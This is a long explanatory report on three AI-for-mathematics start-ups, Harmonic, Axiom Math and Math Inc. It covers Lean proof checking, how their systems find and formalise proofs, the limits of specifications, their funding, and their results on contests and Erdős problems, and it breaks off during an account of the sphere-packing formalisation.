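# Harmonic, Axiom Math and Math Inc.: start-ups building AI for mathematics

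## What are these companies building, and what does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

The start-ups Harmonic, Axiom Math and Math Inc. build AI systems that write mathematical proofs a computer can check step by step. Harmonic, founded in 2023, makes Aristotle, which searches for proofs of mathematical statements and now also of statements about software and chips. Axiom Math makes AxiomProver, which also began by solving mathematical problems and which the company is now starting to apply to code. Math Inc. makes Gauss, an AI agent that translates mathematicians' existing proofs into checkable form.

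All three companies start from the same problem. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write a proof that reads well but is wrong. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) gives an example from Harmonic's system of the same name. On a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for secondary-school students, the system wrote that a sequence of positive whole numbers becomes strictly decreasing, and that this can happen only if the sequence eventually stays constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence never stays constant, and a sequence of positive whole numbers cannot keep decreasing for ever. The mistake is easy to miss because the surrounding text uses "decreasing" for three different things.

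Finished papers have the same problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and fewer than half included any machine-checkable code. Three of the papers without such code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians. Human referees can find such errors, but Harmonic's researchers point out that checking a complicated proof can be almost as hard as writing one.

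### Lean and its kernel

The companies' answer is Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Here is a complete theorem with its proof, from Lean's reference manual:

```
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

Everything between the first colon and `:=` is the statement, and `by rfl` is the proof. The name `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that a thing equals itself. Lean builds the natural numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly taking the next number, and it defines addition in the same terms. It computes 1 + 1 as the number after the number after 0, which is also what 2 stands for. Both sides are the same object, so Lean accepts the proof.

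If the 2 is replaced with a 3, `rfl` fails. The manual also includes an attempt to prove 1 ≠ 1, which Lean rejects with a message that the proposition is false. But if an author writes `sorry` in place of a proof, the file still compiles, with a warning. A careful reader therefore asks Lean to list every axiom the theorem depends on. A finished proof uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones. If the theorem or anything it depends on uses `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`. Any extra axiom is listed under its own name.

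Authors use tactics, small programs like `rfl` that generate pieces of proof, so that they don't have to write out every logical step of a serious theorem. They also draw on Mathlib, a shared library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts it at nearly 300,000 theorems. Whatever the tactics produce then goes to the kernel, a small program that only checks proofs in Lean's core language. According to Lean's manual, this means a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. The same check applies to an AI's output. Aristotle can guess, get a lemma wrong or produce a circular argument, but the kernel rejects the result if it is not a valid proof.

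The reader must still trust the kernel, and in July 2026 the kernel had a bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura traces this to a programming mistake, which his team fixed within an hour of the bug report. The false proof had also passed an out-of-date copy of nanoda, an independent checker, because of a second, unrelated bug. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, including one with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. A user can run the same proof through all of them. Some risk remains, but it is small compared with the risk that a language model has made a mistake in a long argument.

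### How Aristotle finds a proof

In 2025, Harmonic described the version of Aristotle that solved five of that year's six IMO problems. It has three parts: a search for Lean proofs, a reasoning system that proposes lemmas, and a geometry solver.

The search begins with Lean code in which `sorry` marks each missing proof. At any point Lean can display what remains to be proved and which facts are available, a snapshot that Harmonic's researchers call a state. A large language model reads the state and the steps taken so far, then proposes a next step of one or more lines of Lean. Lean runs the step and returns an error if it does not apply, or one or more new states if it does. For instance, a step can split the task of proving "A and B" into two states, one for proving A and one for proving B.

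To prove a state, Aristotle needs only one step that works, but a step works only if every state it leads to is proved. Aristotle therefore picks the step that looks most promising and then goes to the hardest of the resulting states, because time spent on the easy ones is wasted if the hardest can't be proved. The same language model estimates how promising each state is, and the search adds a bonus for steps it has seldom tried, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero does. The search treats states that differ only superficially as one. It can also try to prove the negation of a state's goal, and it abandons that branch if it succeeds.

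On hard problems the second part does the planning. In the *Aristotle* paper it runs as follows:

1. The model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. It breaks the proof into lemmas, each with a very short proof of its own.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean returns error messages, and the model corrects the translations.

The search then tries to prove the lemmas before the theorem. If it can't prove the theorem, the model gets the list back with each lemma marked proved or unproved, keeps the proved ones and proposes new ones around them. Harmonic's researchers admit that this is noisy, since the informal proof typically has gaps and some lemmas are stated wrongly in Lean. But the target theorem stays fixed, so a badly stated lemma wastes time without making the final result false. Aristotle fixed its flawed argument about decreasing sequences this way, keeping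 the idea and filling in the logic.

A separate program, Yuclid, handles plane geometry outside Lean. It first uses a numerical drawing of the figure to find which of its rules could apply. It then repeatedly deduces new facts from those rules and from systems of equations about lengths and ratios, until it reaches the conclusion or can deduce nothing more. Harmonic requires a machine-verified solution for geometry problems too.

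To train Aristotle, Harmonic started from an existing language model and a collection of mathematical statements. The collection was too large to translate into Lean by hand, so Harmonic built a system to do it. Aristotle then searches for proofs of these statements. Harmonic trains the model to propose better steps using only the proofs that Lean accepts, minus the trivial ones. It also trains the model to judge which proof states are promising, using the states that Aristotle proved, disproved or failed to settle. During the IMO, Harmonic did something similar for single problems, retraining the model on the records of a failed attempt before trying again.

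People still did one job by hand, which was to translate the contest problems themselves into Lean.

### Finding a proof and translating one

Harmonic and Axiom both began with finding proofs, according to a New York Times article republished by Malaysia's The Star as *AI writes buggy code. A silicon valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Math Inc. became known for autoformalization, which uses AI to turn an existing written proof into Lean. Hales lists its work on the prime number theorem in September 2025 as an early milestone, but calls it a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. Scientific American reports that in the weeks after formalizing parts of a later project, on sphere packing, the company set that project aside to improve its software, Gauss, until it seemed able to translate a mathematical work without human help.

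Translating a proof into formal language is hard work because mathematicians leave out whatever they expect a colleague to fill in. In *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto gives the example of a single theorem that took 39 definitions and lemmas in Lean, while the entire original paper had 19. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, done before AI could help, took about 20 years of human work.

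The division between the companies is no longer sharp. Aristotle autoformalizes its own lemmas, and Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, told the physics publisher AIP that Axiom's tools take an informal proof, formalize it in Lean and check it. Still, finding a proof and translating one offer different assurance. If an AI finds a new proof in Lean, the code is the proof. If it translates a paper, a reader may well want to know whether the paper is right, and a successful translation does not settle that, because the AI can depart from the written argument wherever a different one compiles more easily. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean version does not follow the argument in the paper. The theorem still has a checked proof, but the check does not cover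 the paper's argument.

### What the checker cannot know

According to its manual, Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that the statement is the intended one. A specification is the exact statement of what a theorem, program or chip is supposed to satisfy. If the specification is wrong, even a valid proof doesn't guarantee what was intended.

Xena gives the example of someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The statement compiles, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because no proof of the statement will ever pass. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a theorem too easy to prove. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no numbers can meet, the theorem becomes true only because it applies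 to nothing, and Lean will accept a proof of a line or two.

Such errors are common when machines write the statements. *Euclean* (2026), a project on translating geometry problems into Lean, tested Aristotle on 100 machine-written statements and reports 25 as proved and 19 as unresolved. By subtraction, more than half were dropped as false or trivial. Having an expert read the statement helps when it is two lines long, but helps much less with something like Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the catalogue of the building blocks of finite symmetry. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. In November 2026, the mathematician behind Xena had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. He thought the strongest evidence that they are right was that the proof went through. This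 is decent evidence, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it is not a machine-checked guarantee.

The difficulty is worse with software. Harmonic's *Aristotle* product page illustrates the service with a file called heartbleed.c and the property "The response is never longer than the request." The file is named after Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A client could send a server a short message, claim that it was long and ask for it back. The server returned as many bytes as the client had claimed, filling the remainder from adjacent memory, which sometimes contained passwords.

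In Harmonic's system a fixed compiler, with no AI in it, turns the C code into Lean. An AI turns the English sentence into a theorem, roughly:

length(response(r)) ≤ length(r), for every request r.

Suppose Lean accepts a proof that the server never returns more bytes than it receives. An attacker who sends 20 bytes then gets at most 20 back, so the original attack fails. But a server that answers every request with an empty message also satisfies the theorem, as does one that returns 20 bytes of another user's password instead of the 20 it received. An attacker could get more data by sending a longer request. Requiring the response to repeat the client's message byte for byte would rule out both servers, but it would still allow a server to answer a client it should refuse, or to take an hour to respond.

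Harmonic writes on the same page that "a result never rests on the AI being right." This is true of the proof, but the AI also chooses the Lean theorem that represents the English sentence, so a user who cannot read Lean has to trust that the two match.

An experiment from April 2026 illustrates how much protection a good specification gives. AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes using an AI to put the program through over 105 million test runs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte file could crash the part that opens archives, which nobody had proved anything about, and the tests also exposed a memory bug in the Lean runtime, the supporting software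 that every Lean program runs on.

Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a more general objection in the New York Times article on Axiom: "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct." Right and wrong are clearly distinct in mathematics, but a social media service has to cope with millions of people doing unpredictable things, and there may be no complete statement of what it should do. He accepts that AI can verify code in some places but doubts that the remaining problems will go away.

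The article prints no reply to him, and quotes Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, only as calling code verification "probably the next frontier". In *AGI needs formal reasoning*, an interview published by Madrona, one of Axiom's investors, she calls mathematics and code "twins". She is referring to the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a statement corresponds to a type of data and a proof of it to a program that produces data of that type. The correspondence is a good reason to expect that a system trained on theorems can learn to verify programs, but it does not help anyone decide what a program should do.

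Harmonic comes closer to an answer by reporting each property as proved, with a list of the proof's assumptions, refuted, with a counterexample the user can run, or unresolved. Refutation is useful in its own right. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 specifications in a code-verification benchmark and showed 23 to be false. None of this catches a property that nobody thought to write down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a firm that sells verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing specifications and assumptions, which concedes a good part of Vasilescu's point. Harmonic's choice of where to start also fits this argument. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle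 to C, which is common in firmware, and Verilog, which is used to design chips. Engineers in these fields often have written requirements to prove things against.

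## Who founded and funds the three companies, and what do they plan to sell?

Harmonic and Axiom have each raised more than $250 million from venture capital firms, while Math Inc. seems to have raised far less. All three started with mathematics and now hope to earn money by verifying software and chips. None of them appears to have published a revenue figure, so the valuations are based largely on the people involved and on customers the companies have only begun to look for.

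### The founders

Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim founded Harmonic in 2023. Achim is chief executive and Tenev is executive chairman, according to SiliconANGLE's *Harmonic AI raises $120M at $1.45B valuation to advance mathematical reasoning* (2025). Tenev is also chief executive of Robinhood, the share-trading company. In January 2026 Harmonic had fewer than 30 employees and planned to grow to between 50 and 75, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic*.

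Carina Hong and Shubho Sengupta founded Axiom in 2025. Hong was born in Guangzhou in 2001, studied mathematics and physics at MIT, won the Morgan Prize for undergraduate research and went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Axiom宣布证明扩展黎曼假设* (2026). She gave up a PhD at Stanford to start the company. Sengupta came from Meta, where he had helped develop the Llama language models. The two met in a coffee shop near Stanford, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). VnExpress' *Building math AI startup* dates the founding to March 2025, but Hong told Madrona that work began the week of the IMO that July, when they had folding tables but no money or software.

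Many of Axiom's first 17 employees had worked at Meta's AI research lab. Hong says this is because larger companies keep starting work on formal proofs and then dropping it. She lists projects at Google, OpenAI and Meta that lost support or staff. Her interviewer, Madrona's Matt McIlwain, thinks commercial pressure ended them. Axiom now has its own investors to satisfy, so it could face the same pressure.

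Hong also recruited her former mentor Ken Ono, who took leave from the University of Virginia. He has a salary and shares in Axiom, according to Physics Today's *Q&A*, so he describes its results as an insider.

Math Inc.'s chief executive, Jesse Han, comes from formal proof, the small research field that the company wants to industrialize. He wrote his PhD under Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. He and Floris van Doorn then wrote a Lean proof that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets. Han next worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop a way to train models on the internal structure of existing formal proofs, according to AI Engineer's *Jesse Han*. In Lean experiments, this raised the share of theorems proved from about 32% to 48%. Han also helped create miniF2F, a set of contest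 problems for testing such systems. Harmonic later advertised Aristotle's 90% score on miniF2F, according to SiliconANGLE's *Harmonic raises $100M at nearly $900M valuation to scale AI model* (2025).

The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman earned his doctorate at Oxford under the Fields medallist James Maynard and proved a 30-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Dahme gives this account in *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, a post for the venture firm Hack VC.

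Christian Szegedy's role is harder to establish. He co-invented batch normalization, a widely used technique for training neural networks, at Google and was later a founding scientist at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In early September 2025 he was chief scientist at Morph Labs, another of Han's companies, according to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). An undated podcast listing, Audible's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, describes him as "now at Math Inc" but gives no title. The podcast discusses Gauss's work on the prime number theorem, so it probably dates from September 2025 or later.

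Szegedy has very probably left Math Inc., although neither his title there nor a leaving date seems to be public. By May 2026, the *Leadership* page of another start-up, AletheAI, listed him as co-founder and chief executive. Dahme's June 2026 post on Math Inc.'s team leaves him out, as does electricsheep's *Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty*, a post for the investor Robot Ventures that Han and Lichtman helped to write. Szegedy may now be a competitor, since AletheAI's *AI for math and science, built by scientists* promises libraries of machine-checked mathematics and tools for verifying scientific software.

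Morph Labs is older than Math Inc. and supplies its computing infrastructure. Han founded Morph and was still speaking as its chief executive in *The infrastructure for the singularity* (Han, 2025). Morph first worked on models that write Lean, then turned to cloud computing for AI agents. Its software can copy a running virtual machine, including its memory, into hundreds of replicas, so many agents can explore different continuations from the same point. This suits Gauss, for which Math Inc. has run thousands of agents at once, each with its own copy of Lean, using several terabytes of memory in total. AI Engineer's *Morph Labs* describes the two companies as partners. Morph also sells subscriptions to other customers.

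### The money

The table lists the known rounds. Dashes mark details missing from the coverage cited here.

| Company | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | September 2024 | $75 million | — | — |
| Harmonic | July 2025 | $100 million | Kleiner Perkins | nearly $900 million |
| Harmonic | November 2025 | $120 million | Ribbit Capital | $1.45 billion |
| Axiom | October 2025 | $64 million | B Capital | $300 million |
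| Axiom | March 2026 | $200 million | Menlo Ventures | $1.6 billion |
| Math Inc. | March 2026 | $15 million | — | — |

The rounds add up to $295 million for Harmonic and $264 million for Axiom. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* also names Sequoia Capital, Index Ventures, Kleiner Perkins and Emerson Collective as investors in its latest round. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) confirms that Nvidia's January 2026 investment was part of that round, so it is not a fourth round.

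Axiom's valuation rose more than fivefold in about five months, during which it got a perfect score on the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. Greycroft, Madrona and B Capital, which had invested in October, invested again in March, according to Axios. Neither Axiom nor Harmonic seems to have raised money since then. A Reuters report of 27 October 2026, carried by KSL as *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, still gives November 2025 as Harmonic's last round, and 凤凰网 on 30 November still gives March as Axiom's.

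Math Inc.'s figure is much less well supported. It comes from a funding database, VCBacked's *Math* (2026), which names Torch Capital, Robot Ventures and Chapter One as investors. The company itself does not seem to have published the amount. Dahme and Robot Ventures explain why they invested but not how much. The database does not list Hack VC, so the true total may well be higher.

### What they say they are building

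Harmonic calls its goal mathematical superintelligence. SiliconANGLE describes this as solving mathematical problems far beyond human ability, which the company expects to speed up physics and engineering too. According to Web Directions' podcast summary *Mathematical Superintelligence*, Tenev and Achim have also talked about an AI that could offer several coherent theories for all physical phenomena by 2030.

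Axiom wants to build an "AI mathematician" that proposes new problems and conjectures as well as proving them. Hong calls mathematics "the perfect sandbox for building superintelligence". One reason she gives in the Madrona interview is speed. An AI that proposes a physical experiment has to wait for the result, while one that proposes a proof can quickly find out whether it works. There is also much less mathematical data than code to learn from, so researchers have to solve the hard problems sooner. These are sensible reasons to start with mathematics, but they don't show that the resulting skill will carry over to subjects where no tool like Lean can check the answers.

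Math Inc. aims to build verified superintelligence, with autoformalization at the center of its plan. In *A new dawn*, the company estimates that Mathlib holds the equivalent of fifty textbooks and says it wants a library a hundred times larger. Agents would add new results and look for definitions that shorten existing results. Each verified proof would be used to train the next generation of agents, which could formalize harder mathematics.

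The companies' plans are more alike than their slogans. Hong has also used "mathematical superintelligence", telling Business Insider that her recruits see it as their legacy. But the founders disagree about what matters most. In its funding announcement, Harmonic credits Aristotle with "eliminating hallucinations", the false statements that language models make with confidence. Hong says hallucination was never her main motivation, because she expects people to bring it under control anyway. The hope of understanding the brain and the universe drew her to formal proofs.

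### Trust and safety

All three companies connect machine-checked proofs with trustworthy AI, and Hong makes the most modest claim. According to TBPN Digest's *Axiom Math raises $200M to build mathematical superintelligence using formal verification* (2026), Hong prefers to treat the model as a black box and verify its outputs, rather than try to understand its internal computations, as some safety researchers do in a field called mechanistic interpretability. This works well for theorems, but not for outputs whose correctness nobody can define exactly, such as an AI's advice on which patients a hospital should treat first.

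According to Web Directions' summary, Tenev and Achim go further and argue that formal verification inherently provides the maximum trustworthiness. This is nearly true of a proof if the kernel that checks it is sound, but it isn't true of the AI that wrote the proof. The same model might also write emails, choose which problems to work on or control other software, and a correct proof doesn't show that it can be trusted to do those things.

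Math Inc. makes the boldest claim. *A new dawn* says that formal mathematics will lead to "superintelligence aligned by default", meaning AI that does what people want without separate work to make it so. Proving this would require a mathematical description of what people want, a model of the world the AI acts in, and a proof that the AI, probably a very large neural network, behaves acceptably there. The essay offers none of these. It does require solutions to pass a second test, "conformance to informal task constraints", but Lean cannot check informal constraints. A person or another AI would have to judge whether a solution meets them, and either can be wrong.

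Verification also doesn't prevent misuse. An extortionist could use it to prove that a program encrypts every file on a victim's disk. A narrower but more realistic safety benefit is that people could refuse to run AI-written code unless it comes with a proof that it has some particular property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. This would limit one kind of damage, though it would not make the AI aligned.

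### From theorems to software and chips

This narrower use is also what the companies want to sell. Tenev told Axios that he expects a world in which "the vast majority of software and hardware will be AI-generated and formally verified". The reasoning is that AI now produces code faster than people can review it. Newcomers share this view, and Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that one of them, &Truth, announced $70 million in seed funding in October 2026 for Lean-based tools that check code in many languages. That is more than four times Math Inc.'s reported total.

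Harmonic has gone furthest towards a product. In January 2026 it offered Aristotle as a free beta and was not ready to say how it would charge. Its service for verifying C and Verilog code went on sale on 27 October. Customers pay for what they use and can run it on their own machines. Harmonic did not disclose a price, according to EconoTimes. For C, Aristotle can prove that a program has no undefined behavior, such as reading past the end of an array. For Verilog, it can prove that a chip never enters a forbidden state, or that it always responds eventually.

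The best-documented case comes from DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego. Researchers from General Atomics used Aristotle to check Verilog code already running in an instrument for measuring the plasma. They report that Aristotle found several rare errors, which might have taken days to find by hand.

In a second exercise they gave Aristotle a research paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours it recreated an algorithm from the facility's control system in C, generated a Verilog version for faster hardware and proved that the two give bit-for-bit identical results. The proof rules out a mistake in the translation from C to Verilog. But if the C version had implemented the paper incorrectly, the Verilog version would contain the same mistake and the proof would still hold.

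The General Atomics researchers reported these results in an abstract for an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop in November. They use the product but don't work for Harmonic, which makes their account more useful than a company's own. But Mitchell Clark, the researcher listed to present the abstract, also praises the product on Harmonic's website, and the figure for time saved is based on the researchers' estimate of how long the manual work would take, not on a timed test.

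Harmonic advertises two more cases on its *Aristotle* page. One involves Tensordyne, a chip company, where Aristotle found bugs "110,000 cycles deep" in the hardest block of a design. These bugs appear only after the design has run for 110,000 clock cycles, so a tool that checks only a short run from the starting state would miss them. Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at Tensordyne, says on the page that Aristotle lets his colleagues check cases "unthinkable with traditional tools". He says it also compares the chip's written specifications with the design and flags ambiguities.

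The other case is LibTomMath, an open-source C library for arithmetic with very large whole numbers. Harmonic advertises code that is 31–38% faster and "proved against the same spec". If the figure holds up, verification could be useful for more than finding bugs. An AI could rewrite working code to run faster, and the proof would catch any change that breaks the specification. Both headline numbers come from Harmonic, and neither has an outside account like the one for DIII-D.

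Axiom's plans have become more specific. When it announced its first round in October 2025, its legal name was Axiom Quant, and SiliconANGLE listed trading algorithms, aircraft and chip design among the possible uses of its technology. By 2026, Madrona was presenting hardware and software verification as the natural first market. TBPN Digest reported that Axiom would spend its $200 million on computing and staff, including people interested in program verification.

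Axiom's main published evidence is a benchmark score reported by Madrona, one of its investors. In its introduction to the interview, Madrona writes that AxiomProver reached 98.93% on a Lean software-verification benchmark where "leading alternatives" score 11–12%. It doesn't name the benchmark, the alternatives or whoever ran the test, so the score can't settle whether AxiomProver is better at this work than Aristotle. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same problems with the same time and computing budget.

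Axiom also offers AXLE, a set of about a dozen tools that make Lean easier and faster to use. People run it with all kinds of AI models, including those of Axiom's competitors. Hong says she was struck by how many use it for verification in blockchain, where a mistake in a program can move money irreversibly. This shows some demand, but it doesn't show that these users would pay for verified code.

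Blockchain also helps explain who invests in Math Inc. Hack VC calls itself a crypto-native firm, and Dahme hopes that the methods Gauss uses on theorems will verify the software that moves money between blockchains. electricsheep gives one related result, a machine-checked proof about FRI, a protocol used in cryptography. Such a proof covers only the protocol, so a program that implements it could still contain bugs.

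Dahme says Math Inc.'s agents would read a customer's material, infer the specification, prove the code correct and extend the proof down to the program that actually runs. Inferring the specification is the risky step, as it is for Harmonic. Dahme also reports early government work involving the verification firm Galois, the research organization RAND and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He gives no contract value or result for any of this work, and no agency account seems to confirm it. He says an earlier DARPA program led to over $100 million in later contracts for other companies, and he seems to hope for a similar outcome.

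Dahme compares Math Inc. to Cadence, which sells software for checking chip designs before manufacture. Chip makers already pay for this because they cannot patch a finished chip. The comparison fits Harmonic's Verilog service better, since its market already has customers, though also established suppliers. Most software companies can fix bugs after release, and no general rule makes them prove AI-written code correct. Dahme acknowledges this difference and says "the central bet" is that verification will become normal anyway.

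## What have the three companies shown in mathematics?

Few customers have reported results yet, so the companies' reputations still depend on their mathematical results. Their systems have solved contest problems and open problems, and have formalized proofs people had already found. These are different skills, so a score in one can't be compared with a score in another. Axiom has the widest range, with results of all three kinds.

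### Competitions

Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, a result *Aristotle* describes as gold-medal-equivalent. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* stresses that the published proofs needed no human checking. But some Olympiad problems require contestants to find a value, such as the largest number with a certain property, before proving it right. In *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025), a discussion thread among Lean users, Joseph Myers asked whether Aristotle had received the problems in "easy mode", with the answer already in the Lean statement. Harmonic's announcement video had given him that impression. If he was right, Aristotle did somewhat less than a human medallist on those problems.

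AxiomProver attempted the Putnam, a contest of twelve problems worth ten points each, in December 2025. Its score has been reported as both 90 and a perfect 120. According to the notes Axiom published with its solutions, AxiomProver solved eight problems by the end of the contest and the other four over the following days, so 120 is the score with extra time. Eight full solutions would earn 80 points, which would be an outstanding score for a student. Carina Hong gave the figure of 90 in an interview with Thought Economics, and she was probably counting a ninth problem that the system solved soon after the deadline.

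Axiom also lists the time and tokens used for each proof. Problem B3 took 43 minutes and 2.9 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and its proof runs to 340 lines of Lean. All twelve problems together used about 105 million tokens. B5, one of the eight early solutions, took 354 minutes, while students get three hours for all six problems in that half of the contest. Unless the 354 minutes is the combined running time of agents working in parallel, AxiomProver had more time than the students even for its first eight problems.

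AxiomProver reportedly scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO. Harmonic and Math Inc. don't seem to have published a contest result for 2026. This may not matter much, since the best systems were already well on their way to saturating Putnam benchmarks by March, according to *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) by Jeremy Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics.

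### Open problems

An open problem tests originality better than a contest does, provided that it really is open and somebody has tried to solve it. Paul Erdős left thousands of questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle proved problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers.

Bloom confirms in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), another thread among Lean users, that the proof is correct and that Erdős did ask the question. But Erdős posed two versions of it. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof does not appear to address it. The easier one is in two obscure problem collections from 1997, and Bloom speculates that Erdős may have miswritten the question there.

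Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes a similar judgment from Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians. He says Erdős left out a key hypothesis, and without it the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Under this criterion, if an increasing list of whole numbers starts at 1 and no later term exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than one, then every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms from the list, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Nobody had noticed the connection until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave the problem to Aristotle, which found and formalized a proof within hours.

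So Aristotle solved an easier problem than Erdős probably intended. Bloom compares the easier version to a mathematical competition problem and doubts that anyone had thought about it seriously. He also places problem 481, which Aristotle proved a few days later, at the easy end of his list.

Problem 728, from January 2026, is a more substantial result, but Harmonic has to share the credit. The theorem says that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ there are infinitely many triples of whole numbers a, b and n for which

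a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, with C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, where k is roughly a constant times log m. The task is then to show that the binomial coefficient (m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m). By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides (2m choose m) is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and 3 + 3 produces two carries, so (6 choose 3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.

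The proof therefore needs an m that produces many carries for every small prime at once. In addition, no unusually high power of such a prime can divide any of m + 1, …, m + k. For large M, a counting argument shows that there are too few unsuitable whole numbers to fill the range from M to 2M, so a suitable m exists.

Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system", though it involved two products. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found the solution and Aristotle certified it. Two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, chose the problem and worked out how to prompt the model. Other people searched the literature, a necessary precaution. Ten days earlier, Barreto had posted an AI proof of problem 333, then learned that Erdős had settled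 it himself in 1977.

By May 2026, five journals had accepted papers based on AxiomProver's proofs of open problems, according to Axios, which got the count from Axiom. The company's researchers state a problem in ordinary language, AxiomProver translates it into Lean and proves it, and mathematicians then write the article. Ken Ono says that in some cases the system produced a complete proof of an open problem by itself in about 24 hours. Acceptance also shows that referees considered the results worth publishing, which Lean can't check, but people chose the problems and wrote the articles.

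Axiom made its most ambitious announcement in late November 2026 when, according to 凤凰网, it said it had proved the extended Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis extends the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to a wider family of functions. It is far more important than any of the Erdős problems above.

### Math Inc. and the sphere-packing dispute

Math Inc. became known in September 2025 for formalizing the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a large number and gives a tight bound on the error. The formalization took three weeks and has about 25,000 lines of code, with 1,100 theorems and definitions. Math Inc. says on its project page that its AI system, Gauss, did most of the work, with "targeted human scaffolding".

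In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025), Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. describes how people helped Gauss. They wrote the blueprint, although a language model supplied some of its informal proofs. When Gauss could not prove a step, it returned an analysis of the failure, and a mathematician added intermediate statements. People also checked the most important Lean statements by hand. Three of the files were adapted from an earlier human project on the prime number theorem, which had taken about 18 months. Jason Rute, a participant in the thread, warns against comparing that time with Gauss's, because many people had joined the earlier project to learn Lean.

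The company's next large project, on sphere packing, caused a dispute. The sphere-packing problem asks how densely equal spheres can fill a space with a given number of dimensions. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the best arrangement in eight dimensions puts the centers on a regular grid called the E₈ lattice. The spheres then fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. In early 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began formalizing the proof. With several colleagues they wrote a blueprint and built the definitions and basic theory that Mathlib lacked.

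The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project* gives the team's account. In autumn 2025 the team welcomed help from AI companies. Harmonic gave it early access to Aristotle, and the team began to receive Aristotle's proofs. Math Inc. reported that Gauss had filled 30 gaps, including a version of a contour integral that had troubled the team for months. The team also designed a common test that would give every company's system the same texts and time limit, but postponed it because only one company was willing and able to take part.

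Math Inc. then stopped writing. On 30 January 2026, Jesse Han met Hariharan in Pittsburgh and asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension eight first, but Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

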